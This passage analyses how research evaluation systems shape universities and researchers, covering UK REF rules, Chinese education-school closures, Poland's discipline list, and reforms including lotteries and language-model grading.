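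What the decline means also depends on the measure. If an economist in a business school stops aiming for tier 3 journals and writes for a specialist journal in tier 2, the leavers' score drops, whether her research has become worse or she has just stopped choosing journals by their ranking.

### Where students can study economics

As universities withdrew from economics research, some also stopped teaching economics as a degree in its own right. Sixteen British universities dropped at least one economics programme between 2003–04 and 2011–12, and 14 of them were new universities. The number of students on economics degrees nationally rose by about half, from 26,000 to 39,000, so demand was not falling overall. Older universities took most of the extra students.

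Johnston and Reeves think research assessment contributed to the closure of economics programmes. A university with a poor result gets little or no research money and may stop replacing economists who leave, until it has too few to run a good degree. Every university that had both left the economics unit and dropped a programme left the unit first, three to 13 years earlier. No university that was in the unit in 2014 had closed a programme.

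The order of events is weaker evidence than it seems that withdrawal led to closure. The recorded closures all happened between 2003 and 2011, and 30 of the 37 withdrawals followed the rounds of 1992, 1996 or 2001, so for most universities the withdrawal had to come first. Grouping the study's figures by type of university also weakens the case.

| Universities that had taught economics | Number | Closed a programme |
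|---|---|---|
| Old, in the research unit in 2014 | 28 | 0 |
| Old, had left the unit | 22 | 2 |
| New, had left the unit | 12 | 5 |
| New, had never entered the unit | 21 | 9 |

Among new universities, those that had left the unit closed programmes at almost the same rate (42 per cent) as those that had never entered it (43 per cent). If leaving had seriously harmed teaching, the first group should have had a higher closure rate. Those universities may have started out stronger and fallen to the second group's level after leaving, but there is no sign of that in the figures. The figures show much more clearly that new universities closed programmes while old ones rarely did.

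New universities also faced other pressures. Johnston and Reeves point out that a struggling programme may reduce its entry requirements to fill places, which lowers its university's position in newspaper league tables. New universities have also long specialised in vocational subjects, so a manager might replace an economics degree with business studies for reasons unrelated to research.

Some of the economics teaching later came back. In 2011–12, 18 new universities offered a single-subject degree in economics, business economics or financial economics. By 2017, 28 offered one called simply "Economics", although none of them had submitted to the economics unit of the 2014 research assessment.

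Where economics disappears, the loss mainly affects students who have little choice of university. Students from poorer families are more likely to attend new universities, and some need to study near home. In 2011–12 no new university north of a line from Preston to Sheffield offered a single-subject economics degree. By 2017 provision had improved in the north of England, but no new university in Scotland offered one.

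### Closing education schools in China

British universities could keep their economists and enter them under another subject, but some Chinese universities closed units in a weak discipline or moved them into other schools. In late 2015 the Chinese government announced the Double First-Class plan, which concentrates support on universities and disciplines that could become world class. Within weeks, Sun Yat-sen University decided to close its school of education. Lanzhou University closed its own in July 2016 and divided the staff and programmes among management, information science and other units. Nankai University put its institute of higher education under its school of government.

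*中國大陸部分大學教育學院遭裁撤整並之研究* (Chou and Ma, 2017) links these closures and mergers to competition for places in the plan. Education research tends to produce results slowly and in forms that are hard to count, so it does badly when a university has to show quick success. Breaking up a weak education school could also strengthen other disciplines that had a better chance of winning a place. Nankai's school of government, for example, already had politics and sociology programmes ranked fifth and seventh in the country.

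Chou and Ma also mention "bundled" evaluation, in which assessors evaluate related disciplines together. A university then cannot enter its strong disciplines and leave out a weak one, so it may prefer not to have the weak one. In Britain, by contrast, a university could avoid an embarrassing result in economics by entering its economists under business.

National discipline rankings might have added to the pressure, but the evidence for this is thin. The education ministry's degree centre invited universities to the fourth round of its discipline evaluation in 2016, after Sun Yat-sen had acted. Its letter to universities, *关于第四轮学科评估第二次数据反馈的函* (2017), lists work from the wrong discipline and duplicate entries among the faults the centre found in the data. Universities had therefore submitted some research under the wrong discipline, by mistake or on purpose. This resembles the sorting of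 research in Australia, but it isn't evidence that the rankings led universities to close departments.

Chou and Ma, who rely partly on press reports and private conversations, also give other reasons for the closures. China was training about 600,000 teachers a year, but only about 30 per cent of them found jobs in schools. Some university leaders may also have decided on the closures with little consultation.

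The closures were also less widespread than the attention to them might suggest. Zhou, Gou and Li (2018), in *教育学科如何适应“双一流”建设*, found that 49 of 56 Chinese research universities still had some kind of education unit in March 2017, including Lanzhou, which had set up a smaller institute of higher education and was still admitting graduate students in two fields. Zhou and his colleagues thought that such a reduction could even help a university that had spread its education research too thinly. A few prominent closures were probably responses to the Double First-Class plan, but the evidence does not show that Chinese universities generally closed departments to improve their rankings.

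### Poland's list of disciplines

Poland's government changed the subjects themselves, whereas in Britain and China universities decided what to do with a weak subject. On 20 September 2018 the science minister, Jarosław Gowin, signed a regulation that recognised 44 scientific and three artistic disciplines. Science in Poland's *Gowin*, a news report on the decision, quotes him complaining that Poland held the world record, with more than 100 disciplines, while the OECD's classification had 38. He wanted broad disciplines that would encourage researchers to work across old boundaries.

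The list was also a tool for evaluation. In *Anthropology?*, the anthropologist Mateusz Laszczkowski (2019) reports that the ministry considered larger disciplines necessary for accurate assessment. This makes some sense, because ranking a discipline with only four departments gives a ministry very little information. But merging small disciplines means comparing departments that do different things.

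Poland merged ethnology and anthropology, which are largely two names for the same subject there, with cultural studies and religious studies to form a new discipline called culture and religion studies. The official justification was weakest in this case, because the OECD classification that Poland had used as its model does recognise ethnology. International associations pointed this out in letters to the minister, which also mentioned that Bronisław Malinowski, one of the founders of modern anthropology, was born in Cracow. The Institute of Ethnology and Cultural Anthropology in Warsaw published the letters as *Poparcie międzynarodowych i zagranicznych organizacji dla przywrócenia etnologii jako dyscypliny* (2018).

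The ministry had planned to merge astronomy too, but the Polish Astronomical Society collected more than 8,000 signatures against this, and astronomy remained a separate discipline. Informatics also avoided a merger. The final list therefore reflected how well each discipline's members could defend it, as well as any principle for dividing up knowledge.

### What depended on the list

In Poland, a discipline's name on a government list mattered even if its departments, staff and students stayed the same, because the list determined how several other rules applied to them.

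Under these rules, each researcher had to choose a discipline for evaluation, and the ministry assigned journals to disciplines. As Laszczkowski understood the rules in January 2019, an article counted only if it appeared in a journal assigned to its author's discipline. The list for culture and religion studies included most leading international anthropology journals, but few if any that were interdisciplinary or specialised in a region. An anthropologist who did fieldwork in a mining town in Kazakhstan might find her best readers among specialists on Central Asia, but an article in their journal would not count.

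This worked against Gowin's stated aim. The merger made it easier for anthropologists to work with scholars of religion, who now belonged to the same discipline. It did not help anthropologists who worked with sociologists or geographers, and the journal rule put such work at a greater disadvantage. A broad category encourages cooperation among the fields it includes, but it also discourages cooperation with other fields if researchers get credit only for work within the category.

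The list affected research funding. Under the old system, the government funded faculties according to their results, and Warsaw's anthropologists belonged to a history faculty with the top rating, A+, which they had helped to earn. Under the new system, their funding would depend more on the lower rating of culture and religion studies, so their income could fall even if their research did not change.

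The other financial effect came from a cost coefficient, the Polish counterpart of England's cost weights. Anthropologists had received slightly more than scholars who work mainly in libraries, because fieldwork costs more. The reform raised the highest coefficient from 3 to 6 but gave culture and religion studies the minimum, so the ministry in effect assumed that a year of fieldwork in a village costs no more than studying religious texts. If a discipline's coefficient fell from 1.5 to 1, for example, the discipline would lose a third of any funding allocated in proportion to the coefficient.

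In Baltic Worlds' *The disappearance of social anthropology* (2019), a group of Polish anthropologists expected degrees to change too, with universities awarding doctorates in culture and religion studies instead of ethnology. The same would apply to the habilitation, a qualification that academics take after the doctorate. Young researchers would then have to explain their degrees to foreign employers, since no other country seemed to have a discipline of that name.

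### What followed from the merger

The international anthropology associations expected that foreign colleagues would have trouble finding their Polish counterparts and that universities would have to rewrite cooperation agreements. A committee of the CNRS, France's national research centre, feared that European funders would lose Polish experts as reviewers. Laszczkowski worried most that university leaders, who had gained more power under the same reform, would eventually close departments whose discipline no longer officially existed.

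Laszczkowski and the anthropologists in Baltic Worlds agree that the cost coefficient fell as an immediate result of the new classification. They also describe the same journal rule, though they wrote too early to see how evaluators would apply it. Departments and degree programmes were still in place in January 2019, so for a time students could take a degree in a subject that was not officially a discipline. These accounts show that the list changed the rules under which anthropologists worked, but not that anyone closed a department, abandoned a regional journal or lost a foreign partner.

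All these accounts date from the first six months after the decree, and their authors wanted the government to reverse it. The authors may still describe the rules correctly, but they had good reason to stress the worst that could happen.

Some anthropologists thought the government had deliberately attacked a critical discipline. Laszczkowski and the anthropologists in Baltic Worlds doubted this, because few people in Poland knew enough about anthropology to see it as a threat. They blamed a drive for efficiency combined with ignorance of what anthropologists do. They also blamed themselves for making it easier for officials to misunderstand them, by using several names for their subject and failing to present a common front. If they are right, the ministry nearly abolished a discipline without having a view about its research.

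The merger lasted four years. According to Jagiellonian University, a new classification restored ethnology and cultural anthropology as a separate discipline on 11 November 2022, while keeping culture and religion studies. The government also added Polish studies, international relations, biotechnology, biblical studies and several others. The changes brought the total to 53 scientific and three artistic disciplines, partly reversing Gowin's attempt to keep the number down.

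The reversal provides a way to test the predictions. If the journal rule changed what anthropologists did, they should have published less in regional and interdisciplinary journals after 2018 and more after 2022. Polish sociologists, who kept their own discipline throughout, should show no such pattern. But an article can take several years to get from fieldwork to print, so many of those that appeared during the merger probably came from projects that began before it. Doctoral topics might be a better test, because a student who started in 2019 could choose a subject with the new rules in mind.

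## Evaluation systems designed to resist the effect

Poland restored anthropology to its list after four years, but few governments have stopped evaluating research. Most reformers keep the evaluation and try to give people less reason or opportunity to improve their scores instead of their research. Each remedy is meant to weaken a premise of the argument that targets fail. Extra indicators and expert readers are meant to make the score track quality better. Secrecy and caps on outputs are meant to make gaming harder, and smaller rewards and lotteries are meant to make it less worthwhile.

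### Several indicators, or hidden ones

In the earlier worked example, gaming cut the correlation between score and quality from 0.71 to 0.5. Suppose a ministry replaces its single indicator with the average of four. If luck affects each indicator separately and different researchers game each one, much of the error cancels out and the correlation rises to 0.76. If the same people game all four equally hard, only the luck cancels out and the correlation rises to just 0.55.

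Under Italy's promotion thresholds, a single self-citation could raise both a candidate's citation count and their h-index. Using several measures seems to work better when different organisations control them, as they do with American business school rankings.

Manheim also considers keeping the measure secret, choosing it at random or choosing it after the work is done. A ministry could tell chemists that it will judge them by one of ten indicators, drawn by lot at the end, so that they could not concentrate on any one of them. But secrecy makes people suspect unfairness, and they cannot improve if they don't know what the evaluator wants.

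Britain's RAE grew out of protests against poorly explained cuts, yet the REF still keeps the grades of individual outputs private. This protects authors but leaves heads of department with no graded examples to learn from. They use journal lists instead, so the secrecy may have made those lists more influential.

The REF also settles its rules late. REF 2029 (2026) published the final guidance on 11 November 2026, when nearly three quarters of the eligible period for outputs (January 2021 to December 2028) had passed. Authors could not tailor their early work to the final wording, but universities can still use it to choose which finished outputs to submit.

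### Declarations and the case for counting

The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), which a group of journal editors and publishers drafted in December 2012, is mainly about the impact factor. Signatories agree not to use journal metrics to judge the quality of individual articles or to make hiring, promotion or funding decisions. Universities that sign should also state their criteria openly and consider outputs such as datasets and software.

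The Leiden Manifesto of 2015 sets out ten principles for research evaluation. Its five authors include Hicks, Waltman and Rafols, whose work on Australian output, journal categories and interdisciplinary research came up earlier. The manifesto recommends using numbers to support expert judgement rather than replace it, letting researchers check the data about themselves, and using several indicators because a single one invites gaming. But it also calls for evaluators to be open about their methods, which rules out most of the secrecy that Manheim considers.

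The Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA) grew out of an agreement published in Europe in 2022. Its members commit to relying mainly on peer review, recognising a wider range of contributions, abandoning inappropriate uses of the impact factor and h-index, and not using university rankings to assess researchers. They should publish an action plan within about a year of signing and show progress within five years, which gives the earliest members until 2027 to show progress.

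Showing that signing changed a decision would take records of who applied for a post, who got it and where they had published, from before and after the signature, at universities that signed and universities that did not. Such direct evidence is scarce. The indirect evidence from Britain is discouraging, since universities kept using journal lists even though the REF barred its panels from using them. Stephen Curry, Elizabeth Gadd and James Wilsdon later reviewed the use of metrics for the British funding bodies. The first of their ten recommendations, according to the Research on Research Institute's *Harnessing the Metric Tide is published today*, was to put principles into practice. They also advised against running the REF on metrics alone.

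DORA, the Leiden Manifesto and CoARA all favour peer judgement over counts. It is harder to impress a specialist who reads a paper carefully than to cite it. But friendships, rivalries and schools of thought can bias specialists. Italy adopted its thresholds partly to curb such favouritism, and fewer unproductive researchers won promotion afterwards. An applicant with no patron can show that she has published more than the winner, but she can hardly disprove a committee's opinion that the winner is more promising. Peer review also did little to help heterodox economists in Britain, where nearly everyone on the economics panel was mainstream.

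Counts can act as a check on a committee without deciding the result. For example, a university could require a written explanation whenever a committee appoints someone whose counts are much lower than the other finalists'. Candidates would gain less from padding their records than under a threshold, because the committee could overrule the count with a good explanation.

### Whose work a university submits

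In REF 2014, universities could raise their grades by leaving people out. After the Stern review, universities in REF 2021 had to enter everyone with significant responsibility for research. They also had to submit an average of 2.5 outputs per full-time post, down from four per person in REF 2014. Submitted staff rose from about 52,000 to 76,000 full-time equivalents, while submitted outputs fell from about 191,000 to 186,000.

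This removed the easiest way to get a better grade. A university could still exclude a weak researcher by moving them to a contract without research duties, which is worse for that person than being left out of one submission.

The cap also removes most of the reward for volume. A chemist who splits one study into four short papers gains nothing if her department needs only two or three from her, and the department loses if the short papers earn lower grades. Writing more papers still helps a little, because the department can choose from a longer list. If grades vary by luck around the same average, the best of two papers is typically about 0.6 standard deviations above that average, and the best of ten about 1.5.

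REF 2029 separates outputs from individual staff. According to the Political Studies Association's *Research Excellence Framework 2029*, national staff records will determine the size of each unit, and the unit will again have to submit 2.5 outputs for each full-time post. In December 2025, the REF 2029 team announced that it had removed the minimum of one output per person to avoid putting pressure on individuals. Under the REF 2029 output rules, a unit should normally submit no more than five outputs linked to any one person and must explain any excess.

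The link is a research job of at least one day a week, held for at least a year. For most outputs, the author must have held it at the submitting university during the two years or so before publication, so a university usually cannot acquire an article by hiring its author just before the deadline. Books and other long projects are a partial exception, since an author can bring them to a new employer within five years of publication.

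Manheim recommends that, before adopting a measure, designers imagine how people would game it. A hypothetical department has 20 full-time researchers with five eligible outputs each. Ten earn 3.4 stars for every output and ten earn 2.6, so the average for the whole department is 3.0. The table shows what the department could achieve under each set of rules.

| Rules | Staff who count | Outputs | Average grade |
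|---|---|---|---|
| REF 2014, everyone entered | 20 | 80 | 3.00 |
| REF 2014, stronger half entered | 10 | 40 | 3.40 |
| REF 2021 | 20 | 50 | 3.24 |
| REF 2029 | 20 | 50 | 3.40 |

In 2014 the department could reach 3.4 only by leaving out half the staff on whom its funding depended. In 2021 each of the weaker ten had to supply an output. In 2029 it can take all 50 outputs from the stronger ten and still count all 20 staff. The grade then describes its best work, which may be all that the funding bodies want to know, but it no longer distinguishes the department from one with 20 researchers who all score 3.4.

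The main safeguard is a statement in which each unit describes its range of research and explains any important gaps in its submission. Panels will read this unscored statement, together with data on how many outputs are linked to each person, when they judge the unit's research environment. REF 2029's *Panel criteria and working methods* includes lists of broad research areas for deciding whether a submission is representative. These lists are another classification scheme. If the economics list had no entry for post-Keynesian work, for instance, a department could leave that work out and still look representative.

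Roberts (2026), in *Final REF 2029 guidance arrives*, reports that the new rules also require universities to be able to show why an output belongs in the unit where they entered it. That should discourage arbitrary sorting, though a university with economists in its business school can easily justify its choice. The four main panels have agreed on shared criteria and definitions of quality for the first time, but they still differ over citation data. Panels A and B will use it in different ways, only one subject panel under C will use it, and D will not.

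### Ten thousand words on the research environment

In REF 2029, outputs (Contributions to Knowledge and Understanding) make up 55 per cent of the result, Engagement and Impact 25 per cent, and Strategy, People and Research Environment (SPRE) 20 per cent. SPRE covers how a university's plans, employment practices and support for staff help people do good research. Its predecessor in REF 2021 was worth 15 per cent. According to REF 2029 (2025), the funding bodies had planned to raise that weight to 25 per cent and call the element People, Culture and Environment.

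SPRE is a reasonable response to the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described. If a university earns money only for publications, it has little reason to spend time on training technicians or dealing with bullying, so the funding bodies now reward some of that work too. However, they have to judge it mostly from what universities write about themselves.

In the column *Does the final shape of REF 2029 answer its culture critics?*, Haldane (2026) reports that each university will write a 10,000-word statement about the whole institution and another of the same length for each unit. The institutional statement is worth 60 per cent of SPRE, or 12 per cent of each unit's overall result. At a university with 1,000 full-time researchers and 2,500 outputs, this one document therefore counts for as much as about 545 outputs, and it is much easier to improve.

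Nigel Thrift, a former vice-chancellor of Warwick, objected in 2023 that narratives were a "particularly unreliable means of judging things". The funding bodies first planned a tight questionnaire. In the final version, universities must support their narratives with indicators, but can choose them from a long list that includes contract types, success in winning grants, and data on harassment. Using several indicators makes a score more reliable if the evaluator chooses them, but here the university can choose. If a university is average overall and its results on ten indicators vary independently by luck, the best three will typically be about one standard deviation above average, and it can report only those. Panels will also receive standard figures on doctorates, research income and clinical academics, which limits the problem a little.

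One optional indicator is evidence related to the principles of charters and agreements on good practice, so signing a declaration against misusing indicators could help a university's score.

*In the final REF guidance, the devil is not in the detail* (Stroobants and Theunissen, 2026) is more favourable to SPRE. Stroobants, who is vice-chair of CoARA, and Theunissen approve of the templates, which require universities to say who benefits from a policy, what evidence they have and where progress has been limited. They worry about the descriptions of the star levels, because universities use such descriptions to decide what deserves investment. The descriptions hardly mention learning from experience, and they define an excellent environment as one "conducive to producing research of world-leading quality", wording that the pilot had already identified as a problem. Stroobants and Theunissen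 also ask whose view of a policy the panel will read, since managers may call a training scheme a success while researchers have no time to attend it.

They report that the pilot, which included 40 institutions and 115 unit submissions, showed that panels can assess research culture meaningfully. But no funding depended on the pilot's grades, so it could show only that assessors could tell good environments from poor ones in honest descriptions, not whether they still can when funding depends on what universities write.

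Experience with grant proposals gives some reason to doubt it. Müller (2026), in *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge*, draws on almost four decades as an applicant and evaluator. He thinks more detailed criteria mostly reward people who are better at writing to them. He mentions consultants who advertise a 65 per cent success rate for one European scheme, about three times the average. This figure does not show that their writing wins grants, since they may choose promising clients, but their business depends on applicants believing that it does.

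Narratives may also favour some kinds of research over others. Kelarakis argues in *The Karateka vs the Sumo Wrestler* that slow, specialised work has fitted poorly into REF narratives, although he hopes the larger weight for environment will encourage universities to protect it.

### Smaller rewards and lotteries

A funder can also keep the same score but attach a smaller reward to it. In Frankel and Kartik's model, halving the reward raises a correlation of 0.71 between score and quality to 0.89. They also prove that an evaluator who can make a binding promise should give scores less weight than they will later seem to deserve. The promise has to be binding because the evaluator would do better to use the scores fully once they are in, and researchers can foresee this.

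A ministry controls only the rewards it attaches to an evaluation itself, and others can add their own. In Norway, for example, university managers added their own publication targets. The REF informs the allocation of about £2 billion a year, but it also affects reputations, and newspapers would still rank departments if the budget were smaller.

In project funding, a partial lottery weakens the reward for a higher review score. Reviewers reject the weak proposals, and the funder draws lots among some or all of the rest. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only among proposals that its panels cannot separate, while the British Academy has included every small-grant application that passed a quality threshold.

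Suppose a funder has 100 proposals and money for 20. If it funds the 20 highest-ranked proposals, moving from 21st place to 20th raises an applicant's chance of a grant from zero to 100%. If it instead picks 20 at random from the top 40, moving from 41st to 40th raises that chance from zero to only 50%. Applicants then have less to gain from polishing their proposals, though those near the new cutoff still gain something.

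The lottery also leaves some of the best proposals unfunded. If scores and quality are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, the top 20 proposals average 0.70 standard deviations above the mean in quality, and the top 40 average 0.48. Even if the lottery ended all the gaming in the worked example and the correlation returned to 0.71, the winners would average 0.68, about the same as the top 20 without a lottery. The case for such a wide draw therefore depends on other benefits, such as the time researchers save on their proposals or better odds for unusual ideas. A draw among only the proposals that reviewers cannot separate would barely reduce quality, but it would also do little to discourage gaming.

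### Language models as writers and graders

Language models make papers, proposals and narrative statements cheaper to write. You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, model the effect on reviewing. Reviewers can properly check only a share q of the papers they receive, and judge the rest by appearances. If r is the variance of the errors in those superficial judgements divided by the variance of the papers' real value, the correlation between scores and value is

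1 / √(1 + (1 − q)²r)

If reviewers have time to check 1,000 papers and r is 3, the correlation is 1 with 1,000 submissions, 0.76 with 2,000, and 0.61 with 4,000. This formula is too optimistic for the situation You and colleagues describe, because it in effect gives every paper a partial check. If reviewers check some papers fully and skim the others, (1 − q) should not be squared, and the correlations for 2,000 and 4,000 submissions drop to 0.63 and 0.55. These results come from a theoretical model, and the researchers did not measure whether review scores at any journal or conference have become less accurate.

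The REF has some protection from a flood of papers because the number of outputs its panels read depends on the number of staff. Journals have no such limit, and universities often rely on journals when choosing what to submit to the REF.

Language models could make some scores more informative by making writing easier. Müller notes that they help people who write poorly or work in a second language. If everyone's proposals become equally polished, polish no longer affects the ranking, just as equal gaming did not affect it in the worked example. Müller instead expects an arms race that favors those who are best at using the models. He offers no measurements, and either outcome is possible.

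Universities are also trying language models as graders. A 2025 study led by Richard Watermeyer at the University of Bristol examined how British universities used generative AI for the REF and what their staff thought of it. Some universities were already building their own tools. *Pause for REFlection*, HEPI's report on the study, reports that participants broadly agreed the REF would come to depend more on AI, and had suggested using it to score outputs and impact case studies. The study did not test how accurate the grades were.

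Under the final rules for REF 2029, panel members may not upload submissions to an AI tool or use one to judge quality (Salmon, 2026, *An emerging consensus on the need to do the next REF differently?*). Universities set their own rules for using AI to prepare submissions. The University of Liverpool's *Assessment, REF and KEF preparation* allows AI for editing and for modelling possible submissions, but not for decisions about quality or selection.

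Watermeyer and Wilsdon told a conference in December 2026 that the ban on AI grading would be increasingly hard to sustain. Catriona Firth of Research England replied that the REF was no place for experiments because of the amount of money at stake (*REF ‘not the place’ to experiment with AI assessment*, Times Higher Education, 2026). Salmon reports that Firth thought the likely obstacle was public and academic acceptance, more than the models' ability to evaluate research, which is improving rapidly.

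Even an accurate model would be unusually easy to game. A university cannot show a draft to the REF panel, but it could revise the draft a hundred times, grade each version with the same model, and keep the one with the highest grade. You et al. cite a 2024 experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in which an AI assistant helped researchers comply with a checklist, but researchers could also satisfy the assistant with invented justifications. You et al. would rather use AI to check claims that can be shown to be wrong, such as whether a paper's code does what the paper says.

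Firth said that the funding bodies would not adopt a radically different system until they had tested it. Comparing an AI grader's grades with those of past panels would not be enough, because nobody wrote the outputs those panels assessed with the AI in mind. In a better test, some universities would first revise their submissions to get higher grades from the model, and specialists who had not seen its grades would then judge whether the work had improved.
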